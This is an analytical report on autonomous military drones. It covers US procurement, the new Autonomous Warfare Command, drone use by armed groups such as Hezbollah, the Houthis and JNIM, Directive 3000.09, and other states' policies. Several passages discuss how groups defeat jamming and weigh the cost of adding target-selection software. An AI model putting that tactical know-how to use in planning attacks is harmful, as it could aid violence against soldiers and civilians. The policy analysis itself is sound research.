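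The Department of War buys smaller drones through the Drone Dominance Program, which will spend $1.1 billion over two years. Manufacturers compete for orders in a series of trials called Gauntlets. The department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026) puts the first order at 30,000 drones and the target price at $5,000 each, falling to about $3,000. In September the department announced the second trial's winners and planned to buy about 60,000 drones from them (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*).

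The US defence department wants more than 200,000 "artificial intelligence-enabled" drones by 2027, though West's Senate testimony (2026) gives the date as January 2028. Ukraine's 2026 budget covers that many drones about every eight days. Component shortages have slowed the first US deliveries (Roblin 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). The Drone Dominance programme is pushing suppliers to stop using parts from China and other "covered" countries, which probably makes shortages harder to avoid.

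"AI-enabled" could mean anything from boxes drawn around objects on a pilot's screen to automatic targeting. The first trial's result suggests that soldiers still value having a pilot. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* reports that the top score, 99.3 points, went to the Shrike 10 Fiber, which a pilot controls through a fibre-optic cable.

In June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put one manager in charge of developing, buying, testing and fielding most unmanned systems, including software for autonomy and swarming. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) lets this manager halt the fielding of any system but grants no authority over operations. The Pentagon's policy office still leads on policy but must now coordinate with the manager on anything that concerns unmanned systems,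 so the official responsible for buying drones quickly also has a say in revising the rules on autonomy.

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' drone efforts together under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon needs legislation to establish it and is aiming for 1 October 2027. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the way. Its leaders issued a memo on 30 November with three deadlines, which appear in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026):

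- By 4 December, send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services to create career fields in robotics.
- By 31 December, consult Congress on the command's powers over procurement and other matters.
- By 7 January 2027, nominate a commander.

According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned forces and win "the cost exchange". Despite its name, the command could fulfill that mission entirely with piloted drones. Just Security found no reports that the United States had fielded an offensive weapon at level 5, but also no direct official denial. It mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis, as one that might eventually reach that level.

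### Which levels have spread

Levels 1 and 2 have spread widely. Piloted drones, preset targets and terminal guidance are cheap, and armies can use them without trusting software to tell a soldier from a farmer. Manufacturers often describe Level 3 systems, but outsiders can rarely check whether an operator examines each target.

Levels 4 and 5 have spread mostly as features that buyers may or may not use. In 2023 Bode and Watts quoted the chief executive of AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade loitering munition, as saying that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". Outside Ukraine and Russia, the firm evidence for level 5 concerns radar-hunting weapons such as the Harpy, and the strongest allegation of its use against people is still the one from Libya.

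None of these routes reliably limits how much of the decision to use force a military delegates to the drone. Embargoes and export controls aim only to restrict who may own a weapon or component, and they often fail. A seller could lock the autonomous mode or require the buyer to keep an operator in charge, but no public case shows either measure working in combat.

Most of these states have also had little need to go further. Taiwan has not been at war, and the United States could choose many of its targets in Iran in advance. We can therefore infer little about the human-control norm from their restraint. Turkey's response in 2021 is more informative, because STM and Turkish officials evidently thought an accusation of autonomous killing was worth denying. Four years later, STM was advertising a swarm that divides itself up to attack a group of soldiers.

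## What armed groups have adopted

Hundreds of armed groups have attacked with drones, and in nearly every well-described case a person piloted the drone or set its destination before launch. *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), a review by the conflict monitor ACLED, counts 469 insurgent groups, militias, gangs and cartels that had used drones in attacks at least once in five years. Of these, 58 did so for the first time in 2025. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 90% of non-state drone attacks take place in the Middle East and North Africa.

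The number of drone attacks is less certain. The Guardian reports that in Colombia, ACLED recorded 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry recorded 61 and 333. None of these figures separates piloted drones from ones that guide themselves.

### Flying alone and choosing alone

Reports on armed groups often call a drone autonomous when it only flies itself. A drone sent to preset coordinates, like Iran's Shahed, is at level 2 whatever its range, because a person chose the target. In October 2024 a Hezbollah attack drone hit the dining hall of an Israeli army base and killed four soldiers, according to The Insider. Preset coordinates would have been enough for that attack, because the target was a building.

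Terminal guidance is also level 2, even against a moving vehicle. Only a drone that picks its own target reaches level 4 or 5.

Attacks on moving ships are harder to classify. If nobody corrects the drone's course on the way, a sensor has to find the ship at the end. If that sensor would guide the drone to any ship in the area, then the sensor, rather than a person, determines which ship is hit.

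### Who flies what

The Islamic State built the best-known early drone programme in Iraq and Syria in the mid-2010s, without a state sponsor. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, describe how it used drones to drop explosives, spot for artillery and vehicle bombs, and film propaganda. These drones were piloted, which puts them at level 1.

The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, have a far longer reach. XCEPT, a research programme on conflict, puts the range of their drones and missiles at up to 2,600 kilometres. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025) verified at least 25 attacks on commercial ships from September 2024, using missiles, drones and rocket-propelled grenades. The panel had no arms expert while preparing the report and gave no detailed analysis of the weapons, so it's unclear how the drones found moving ships.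 The panel also verified radio recordings in which the Houthis warned two particular ships, so people were evidently choosing some ships individually, at least for threats.

Hezbollah offers the clearest view of how an armed group decides to strike. *Hezbollah's Pivot to FPV Drones Requires Israeli Overmatch* (Institute for the Study of War, 2026) describes a process in which a reconnaissance drone finds the target, a commander approves the strike, and a pilot flies an attack drone into it. Most of the group's recent FPV drones used fibre-optic cable, which Israel can't jam. They caused most Israeli military deaths in Lebanon between the April ceasefire and mid-June 2026. The group's "swarms" were three or more piloted drones arriving close together.

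The al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM carried out 187 drone attacks in the Sahel from 2023 to mid-November 2026. The total is 235 when attacks by the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist group in Mali, and its predecessors are included, according to ACLED data in Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*. Lyammouri (2026), in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, also included Islamic State affiliates and had already counted 245 incidents by early July. JNIM mostly drops explosives from its drones, partly because this lets it reuse the drones.

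The FLA is more skilled. In March 2026, 18 of its pilots flew about 25 drones in two waves against a camp at Gao airport. Many reports called this a swarm, but the attack needed no coordinating software, since 18 pilots each flying one drone per wave could have flown as many as 36. Lyammouri also describes footage in which FLA operators adjust "the lock" to hit a target again as it moves for cover. The drone was at level 2 if this means software was tracking the target, and at level 1 if it only means the pilot's aim.

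Less is known about the other users. Drone attacks by all sides killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan in 2025, according to ACLED figures in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). There is little documentation of how the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) select targets for their drones. Lyammouri credits few non-state forces with coordinated launches on the scale of Gao, but Myanmar's resistance is one of them. Solace Global's *Rise in Drone Warfare by Non State Actors in 2025* (2025) reports that the Jalisco New Generation Cartel in Mexico has a dedicated unit of drone operators.

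The last column of the table gives the level that best fits the public evidence. Dropping a bomb from a piloted drone counts as level 1.

| User | Main attack drones | Level supported |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic State, mid-2010s | Small drones dropping explosives | 1 |
| Houthis | Long-range attack drones | 2 against fixed targets, unclear against ships |
| Hezbollah | Fibre-optic FPVs, larger Iranian-made drones | 1 for the FPVs, probably 2 for the larger ones |
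| JNIM | Commercial drones dropping explosives, some FPVs | 1 |
| FLA | FPVs | 1, perhaps 2 |
| Rapid Support Forces | Drones supplied from abroad | 1 or 2, with little evidence |
| Myanmar's resistance | Adapted commercial drones | 1, with little evidence |
| Colombian and Mexican groups | Adapted commercial drones | 1 |

### The nearest thing to level 5

There is no public evidence that an armed group's drone has chosen a person to attack. In Libya, the forces accused of using the Kargu-2 that way belonged to the UN-recognised government. The best candidate for level 4 or 5 is Iran's 358 missile, an anti-aircraft weapon. After searches of two boats carrying Iranian arms to the Houthis, American officials said the missile loiters in an area looking for a target, according to Binnie's *New Iranian missile reported to be loitering SAM*.

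Sources differ on how the 358 missile finds a target. TWZ's *Bizarre Iranian Loitering SAM Shown To Russian Defense Minister* says the method is unclear. An analyst's note on the Open Source Munitions Portal describes thermal cameras, some of them on the ground, that scan the area before the missile's own seeker locks on. Defense Mirror's *Iranian Loitering Munition "Product-358" Intercepts Turkish Aksungar UAV over Syria* infers from an antenna that an operator can correct the missile's course near the end of its flight. Depending on which account is correct, the 358 could be anywhere from level 2 to level 5. Its intended targets are drones and helicopters, so even an autonomous attack would be closer to the old exception for Harpy than to hunting people on foot.

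A secret level 5 attack by an armed group is possible, but silence from an armed group is stronger evidence that no attack took place than silence from an army. Ukraine had reasons to keep quiet about Chasiv Yar, while an insurgent group whose drones hunted soldiers by themselves would have strong reason to publicize them. Broekaert and Clarke expect that such a weapon could make spectacular propaganda.

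Lyammouri and Niccola Milnes had suggested that JNIM might already be using open-source AI to modify its drones, perhaps to let them fly without a radio link. Broekaert and Clarke want more evidence before accepting this. Lyammouri's 2026 study finds that JNIM had shown no new capability for over a year, which makes the suggestion look less likely.

### Sponsors, shops and teachers

Armed groups get drones from states, from ordinary trade and from people who have already used them in combat. Iran supplies the Houthis and Hezbollah. Sudan's Rapid Support Forces get their drones through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates, according to The Independent, but the UAE has repeatedly denied arming the group.

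A sponsor can send parts instead of complete weapons. Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* draws on more than 800 missile and drone components from seizures in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025. It finds a continuing Iranian supply, along with parts that have many uses. The Houthis now build many of their systems inside Yemen. Some traders who bring them parts may not know they are carrying anything illicit, according to The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains*. Hezbollah has also bought parts in Europe. ABC News' *The threat Israel didn't foresee* describes four arrests in Spain and Germany in 2024 over a network that had bought motors, propellers and guidance electronics for the group's drones.

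Groups in the Sahel appear to rely more on commercial drones. Experts told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that insurgents buy the drones, smuggle them into the desert and refit them, but the reporters could not trace the purchases.

Armed groups can acquire drone skills separately from the drones themselves. An FLA spokesman said Ukrainians had trained its members on a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023. Ukraine's foreign ministry rejects accusations that the country supports illegal armed groups in the region. UN experts say the Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to its West African branches. ADF Magazine reports that the Houthis are helping al-Shabaab and the Islamic State's Somali branch to develop drones.

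### Will groups that ignore the law go first?

Brian Fishman, who once led Facebook's work against terrorist groups, expects terrorists to use autonomous weapons within a few years. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) names three things that hold users back: poor targeting, the losses from a failed mission and the consequences of hitting the wrong people. All three restrain states more than groups that attack soft targets. Software that could tell people apart only by clothing, gender or skin tone would be useless to most armies but good enough for some attackers. Fishman declares a commercial interest, since his company sells safety services to AI developers.

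In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022), computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that once somebody adapts the software of commercial drones for killing, its global spread is inevitable. Software is easier to copy than the skill behind the Islamic State's vehicle bombs, which got worse in 2017 as its engineers died. But four years after Russell's warning, hundreds of groups have drones and none is documented to have carried out a level 5 attack. This is evidence against a rapid spread, though not against an eventual one.

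Attackers don't need autonomy just because they are indifferent to civilian deaths. An attacker who regards everyone in a market as a target can send a drone to the market's coordinates, or leave a bomb there. Recognition software helps only an attacker who wants to hit some of the people present and tolerates some mistakes. Fishman's example of sorting people by skin tone fits that description, and it is the most worrying case because the attacker could be far away by the time of the attack. Most of the groups in the table want something different. Colombian groups mainly attack police, army patrols and rivals, and a drone that confused a rival's men with their own would be a liability. Fishman notes that many terrorist groups calibrate their violence carefully.

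Insurgents also have little to gain from guidance software where defences are weak. Defenders in the Sahel engaged the drones in only ten of Lyammouri's 245 incidents. If those ten attacks all failed, and guidance had let them succeed as often as the rest, successful attacks would have risen by about 4%, well below the 10% needed to justify adding a $50 guidance module to a $500 drone. The true benefit is probably larger, because guidance would also correct pilots' mistakes and the records may omit attacks that jamming defeated. But more than two-thirds of the attacks struck fixed installations such as bases and camps, which pilots can find without software.

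Hezbollah is a harder test because Israel is good at jamming the radio links between pilots and drones. Hezbollah responded by connecting drones to their pilots by cable, which kept the pilots in control. It is not short of pilots either. The Institute for the Study of War estimates that a recruit could be ready in about two months, including basic training, and reports at least 90 operators in southern Lebanon. The Israeli research centre Alma counted 637 Hezbollah drone attacks between 16 April and 21 June 2026, or between nine and ten a day. Even if those 90 operators had carried out every attack, each would have flown only about once every nine or ten days.

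Fibre-optic drones made up under 2% of attacks in the Sahel, although the FLA has had them since July 2025. Lyammouri thinks armed groups there are most likely to respond to better defences in four ways: more fibre-optic cable, larger salvos, reconnaissance from further away and more joint attacks with ground troops. He does not include letting drones pick targets.

Hezbollah uses the later drones in a group attack partly to film the damage done by the earlier ones. With a level 5 drone, the group would need a second, piloted drone to film the result, which would be a minor inconvenience.

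For now the second argument fits the evidence better, but it depends on conditions that could change. Israel is testing ways to intercept fibre-optic drones. It is also preparing for attacks by dozens or even hundreds of drones, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Fortifies Defenses Against 'Swarms of Hezbollah Drones'* (2026). Ninety pilots can't fly hundreds of FPVs at once. Hezbollah could train more pilots, send many of the drones to preset coordinates, or hand more of the work to software. The last option would be most tempting against moving troops, where a mistake is also most likely to kill someone other than the target.

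### Reaching groups through their suppliers

Armed groups can't join the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and a defence ministry's policy on human judgment binds only its own forces. The laws of war already apply to rebels in civil wars, but some ignore them, so a new rule would have to work mainly through the states and companies that supply these groups.

A treaty would have most effect on finished weapons. It could forbid its members to give armed groups any drone with a working level 5 mode, and investigators could examine captured drones. But Iran would have to join and comply, and the existing arms embargo on the Houthis is a poor precedent. Yemen's government seized 750 tons of illicit weapons and equipment in June 2025, yet the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen judged enforcement ineffective. The panel sent 87 official letters and received no reply to 55 of them. The Maritime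 Executive's *UN Report Details Houthis' Attack Capabilities* (2025) attributes the rise in seizures mostly to air strikes on Houthi ports, because the strikes had diverted cargo to government-held Aden.

Commercial suppliers are less able to keep drones and parts from armed groups. A shop can't tell which camera drone will end up in Mali, and motors and small computers have too many ordinary buyers to be banned. Fishman wants companies that host open AI models to watch for abuse, but concedes that this won't stop terrorists who run a model on their own machines. Such measures would slow a group down, and might stop an attacker with little skill.

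Armed groups may learn national practice most directly from the people who train them. Drone crews from Ukraine mostly know levels 1 and 2, so that is mostly what they can teach. If searching without a pilot became routine in Ukraine, veterans could teach that abroad too, regardless of their government's policy.

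## What national policies on human judgment require

The United States has the most detailed public policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to approve each strike. The directive is mainly a procedure for approving new weapons. Its requirements for a drone depend on the drone's operating modes, its targets and whether anyone supervises it.

### From 2012 to 2023

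Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012. Its stated aim was to limit failures that "could lead to unintended engagements", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. From the start, the directive dealt mainly with preventing weapons from hitting the wrong targets, and much less with whether machines should choose targets at all.

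Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, recalls that people misread the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in opposite ways. Campaigners seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people who worked there believed the directive banned them.

The Department of Defense's current directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), replaced the previous version on 25 January 2023. The core of the policy did not change, according to the department's own account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). Horowitz told reporters that month that the timing came from a rule requiring the Pentagon to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, Breaking Defense reported. By 2025 he was giving weightier reasons, including the war in Ukraine, where jamming had shown the need for weapons that can work without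 a link to a pilot. Although the ten-year rule explains the date, the war may help explain why the Pentagon did not tighten the policy when it updated the directive.

The 2023 text incorporates the AI ethical principles that the department adopted in 2020. One of them calls for the ability to deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. A drone with no radio link can meet this principle only if it can detect such behaviour and shut itself down.

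### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive exempts some weapons, including mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides by hand. It lists wire-guided munitions as an example of hand guidance, so it probably also exempts fibre-optic drones that a pilot flies to impact. All other autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons need testing and legal review, and some also need approval from senior officials.

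A weapon needs senior approval if the Pentagon intends it to work autonomously in any of its modes, unless an exemption applies. A drone with a level 2 mode and a level 5 mode therefore needs approval even if commanders expect to use level 2 nearly every time. The exemptions cover supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, vehicles and ships, or deployed drones, against attacking equipment. They also cover autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a jammer does.

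| Weapon | Level | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic drone that a pilot flies to impact | 1 | No, probably outside the directive |
| Drone with terminal guidance and no autonomous mode | 2 | No |
| Drone that proposes targets for a person to approve | 3 | No |
| Supervised interceptors defending a crewed base against drones | 4 | No |
| Supervised gun defending the same base against people on foot | 4 | Yes |
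| Supervised drones hunting vehicles | 4 | Yes |
| Interceptors defending the base with no supervisor | 5 | Yes |
| Drone searching for vehicles without a link | 5 | Yes |

Like the old exception for Harpy, the exemptions depend on the type of target. People can still die under them, because an attacking aircraft counts as equipment even with a pilot inside.

### Two reviews and a waiver

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before troops receive it, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the vice chairman must approve it. A working group that includes lawyers and testing officials advises these officials.

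At the first review, the officials examine the design and test plans. They must verify that commanders can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the area and time its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for new instructions, though a level 5 drone without a link can only break off.

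By the second review, testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including the countermeasures an enemy might use. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it does not work as intended. Crews need training in its limits, and someone must keep monitoring the battlefield for changes that could cause new failures.

None of these requirements sets a maximum error rate. The directive leaves minimum standards of reliability to the research chief, and its glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". It partly accounts for how error rates change with the surroundings. A weapon must go through both reviews again if its operating environment, targets or algorithms differ "substantially" from what officials approved. A drone approved to hunt armoured vehicles on open ground would presumably need fresh approval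 for use in a city. Officials decide whether a week's retraining counts as a substantial difference.

Research, prototyping and early experiments need no senior approval. But using a prototype operationally counts as fielding it, so an American version of the test near Chasiv Yar would probably have needed approval or a waiver. The deputy secretary of defense can waive both reviews in cases of "urgent military need", which the directive does not define. The testing requirements still apply after a waiver. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it grants one.

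The public learns very little about how the Pentagon applies its policy in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on reviews of particular weapons. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as still sharing little information three years later. Just Security infers from the directive that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. The directive's text supports only the weaker conclusion that such a weapon would need approval or a waiver, and outsiders can't see whether any has received either.

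### Why people think it requires a human in the loop

The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive's provisions, and Horowitz writes that the omission was deliberate. He says the necessary judgment comes when a commander authorises force and an operator launches or activates the weapon.

Horowitz's oldest example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected American warships since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly but can switch it to automatic when more missiles arrive than a person can track. That is level 4 on the scale used here, and it falls under the exemption for defensive weapons. He then imagines an air-to-air missile fired where communications don't work. After launch, it uses image recognition to look for a target, and nobody can call it back. He compares it to existing radar-guided missiles, but with a smarter seeker. This missile is level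 5.

The missile example shows how much the American standard can permit. Nobody judges the particular aircraft the missile hits, and the same reasoning could cover a drone that hunts foot soldiers. Horowitz thinks it would be much harder to show that such a drone could tell whom it may lawfully attack, and he expects an autonomous tank to need close oversight for similar reasons. Test results and the laws of war would then keep the drone out of service, since the judgment standard alone would not.

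Officials nevertheless keep saying that the directive requires a human in the loop, which it doesn't. In June 2026 NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a defence official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". Horowitz offers two explanations. Senior leaders in a very large organisation sometimes misstate policy, and "loop" can refer to the whole operation or to each shot. Somebody always authorises the operation, so a person is in the loop in the first sense even if nobody approves the individual shots. American nuclear policy adds to the confusion, because in 2022 it did promise a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear weapons.

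The phrase is also reassuring, and it accurately describes many weapons that American forces use. Reporters who hear it from the Pentagon can cite an official source. Horowitz objects that the myth discourages developers from projects the rules allow. It may also lead voters to believe they have a protection that a defence secretary could drop without changing the directive.

### Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive and ordered annual reviews after that. No updated text was public by early December, so nobody outside government can say what, if anything, has changed. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publishing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, which could hold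 some of the new rules.

In the memorandum, the administration blames earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. It argues that competitors meanwhile fielded autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that policy on this technology needs frequent revision because it can be out of date within six months.

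The memorandum never mentions human judgment, but it does require military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Read strictly, this would exclude a drone that searches for targets while out of radio contact. A looser reading would allow such a drone if a crew could inspect the results after each sortie and correct the software before the next one.

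Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a letter of objection a week after the memorandum. He doubted that the Pentagon could analyse the risks properly in 90 days and warned of attacks on American troops, allies and civilians. He also argued that if a hastily fielded weapon killed people in a country that hosts American bases, that country's government might withdraw permission for American forces to operate there, so an adversary would have a reason to trick the weapon into killing people there. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. He had received no reply when NOTUS spoke to him the week after he sent the letter. He told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision to kill makes it easier to go to war.

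These objections apply to a rushed or weakened directive, and without the new text it is impossible to tell whether the Pentagon has produced one. Horowitz is less worried, because he trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. An update could instead extend the policy. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. The House version of the annual defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. An analyst in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called that a "big change".

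Because the current directive applies only to weapon systems, it would not normally cover software that compiles a target list. A strike in Iran shows why this might matter. Early in the 2026 war, American forces mistakenly hit a girls' school that they had listed as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS. When a list contains such an error, a person can approve every launch against its targets and still kill the wrong people.

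### The Senate's attempt to make it law

A defence secretary can rewrite or cancel a directive, but only Congress can repeal a law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to write the judgment standard and the existing review process into the annual defence bill. The text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

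The committee's text goes further than the directive. Weapons would have to let an operator supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and they would have to supply monitoring data and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses. The targeting records could settle disputes like those over Libya and Zaporizhzhia, at least for American weapons and for investigators with access.

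If the final law required live supervision during every attack, it would rule out level 5. If it required only that the equipment permit supervision, a commander could still send a drone beyond the range of its link. NOTUS notes that the bill doesn't specify what human judgment would involve. Most of the provisions in Liang's account concern what the machine must be able to do, with little about what the person must know before approving an attack.

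Testing could also weaken while the legal standard stays the same. The bill would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for showing that these weapons work against adaptive enemies. This year's Pentagon budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

None of this was law in early December. The House Armed Services Committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion, and its *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists no compromise text. On 3 December lawmakers were still deciding what to include in the bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

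### A limit set by a supplier

The American company Anthropic tried to set its own limit on the use of its AI model, Claude. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, Liang reports, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describes two conflicting rulings. In August a federal court in California found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the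 full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November. The argument for the government is that officials answerable to voters and the law should decide how to fight, and that troops can't rely on a tool its maker might restrict during a war. Memorandum 11 applies this to all suppliers by requiring that none be able to disable or secretly alter military AI. The argument for Anthropic is that a company may know its model's weaknesses best and should be free to refuse a use it considers unsafe, particularly when national policy forbids so little. Even a victory for Anthropic would restrict only its own models, and cheap drones can select targets with small recognition programs from many other suppliers.

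### Britain, China, Russia and Israel

Other military powers have published less than the United States about how they approve weapons. Much of what outsiders know comes from policy papers and statements to the expert group in Geneva. These show what a government will defend in public, but not what its commanders are allowed to order.

| State | What it rejects | What it accepts | What it leaves undefined |
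|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No type of autonomous weapon as such | Levels 4 and 5, usually after senior approval | "Appropriate levels" of judgment |
| United Kingdom | Weapons that select and attack without suitable human involvement | Limits set before launch, in some contexts | How much involvement each context needs |
| China | Weapons that combine five extreme features | Highly autonomous weapons that people can suspend at any time | Weapons between those descriptions |
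| Russia | Nothing beyond what existing law forbids | Whatever form of control each state chooses | The minimum amount of control |
| Israel | Nothing beyond what existing law forbids | Autonomy with human judgment at some stage | Which stage, and how much judgment |

As written, none of the five policies requires a person to judge each target. Ukraine's reported rule on the final decision is stricter than all of them.

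Britain comes closest to a prohibition. In its 2022 policy on military AI, the Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". But it explained that this could mean either live supervision or limits built into the system's operating instructions, so a level 5 drone confined to a small area for half an hour might qualify. The advantage is that requirements can differ between a ship's defences and an attack in a city. The drawback is that the ministry decides what each context requires, so critics have no fixed standard to judge it against.

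China told the Geneva experts in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, which would have left states free to develop them. Its definition was very narrow, covering only weapons that were lethal, operated without human control throughout their task, could not be stopped once started, killed regardless of circumstances or target, and learned in ways that exceeded human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, since it might attack their own troops. The drones tested near Chasiv Yar had no link to an operator, but nobody has reported that they learned new behaviour in flight, so the proposed ban would probably not have covered them.

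In 2022 China added a category of acceptable autonomous weapons, which people must control and be able to suspend at any time. A drone that hunts only tanks but can't be recalled seems to fit neither this category nor the one China would ban. China's defenders can argue that a narrow ban is easier for rival powers to accept, but such a ban would exempt almost every drone now in use.

Russia maintains that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own methods of control. It has suggested limits on targets, time and area, much like those Carey proposes. Its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon excludes "ordnance", a term that arguably includes single-use attack drones. If it does, the definition would exclude the Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia even if they had chosen their own targets.

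Israel also opposes a new treaty. Its delegates have argued that better sensors and more precise weapons could reduce civilian deaths, and that people exercise judgment throughout a weapon's development, testing and use. Harpy easily fits that position, because engineers decided which radar signals it would attack and a commander decides where to launch it. Israel has not published an equivalent of the American directive, so outsiders cannot tell whether a drone designed to hunt people would need any further approval.

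## Whether those policies changed what other states do

From 2023, the United States asked other governments to adopt principles drawn from its own policies on military AI. One measure of its influence is how far they went. A government can borrow American wording, then make a public commitment, then change how it buys and reviews weapons, and finally change how its crews fight. Each step is harder than the one before, and a government can stop at any of them.

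A state might have taken the same step without the American policy. A general might refuse a drone because it is unreliable, without ever having heard of Directive 3000.09. American influence is more plausible if a change followed the policy, closely resembled it and was more common among American partners than elsewhere.

### Borrowed words

The clearest example of borrowing is NATO's AI strategy of October 2021. Five of its six principles for responsible use match the five the Pentagon had adopted the year before, and the sixth is lawfulness. The wording on shutting down systems that behave in unintended ways is nearly identical. As a NATO member, the United States was partly endorsing its own policy, but 29 other governments accepted the text too.

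The Geneva drafts are weaker evidence. The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" combines "judgement", the word Washington prefers, with "control", the word treaty supporters prefer. But the CCW decides by consensus, so the United States could have blocked any text that omitted "judgement". Some of the vocabulary also developed independently of American policy. Britain's old definition of autonomy, which required a machine to understand "higher-level intent", dates from a 2011 doctrine note, a year before the first American directive.

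### The Political Declaration of 2023

The State Department presented its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023, three weeks after the Pentagon reissued its directive, and issued the final version in November. The declaration's ten measures are not legally binding. They include carrying out legal reviews, having senior officials oversee high-consequence uses such as weapons, and training users to understand a system's limits. States are also expected to test a system throughout its life and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

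The February draft called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard in the American directive. The November version kept only "appropriate care". The State Department also dropped a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. None of the ten measures requires a person to choose or approve a target, so an army could send out a well-tested level 5 drone and still comply.

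Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, including most of NATO, Japan, South Korea, Israel, Turkey and Ukraine. China, Russia, India and Iran had not. The document would not exist without American diplomacy, so this is real influence at the second step. But endorsement required little of states. They agreed to describe publicly their commitment to the measures, but faced no deadline or inspections. Israel and Turkey could endorse it without giving up any weapon they were known to make.

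### Three summits

The Netherlands and South Korea led a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China endorsed the joint statement at the first, in The Hague in 2023, according to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. In Seoul in 2024, more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel were not among them.

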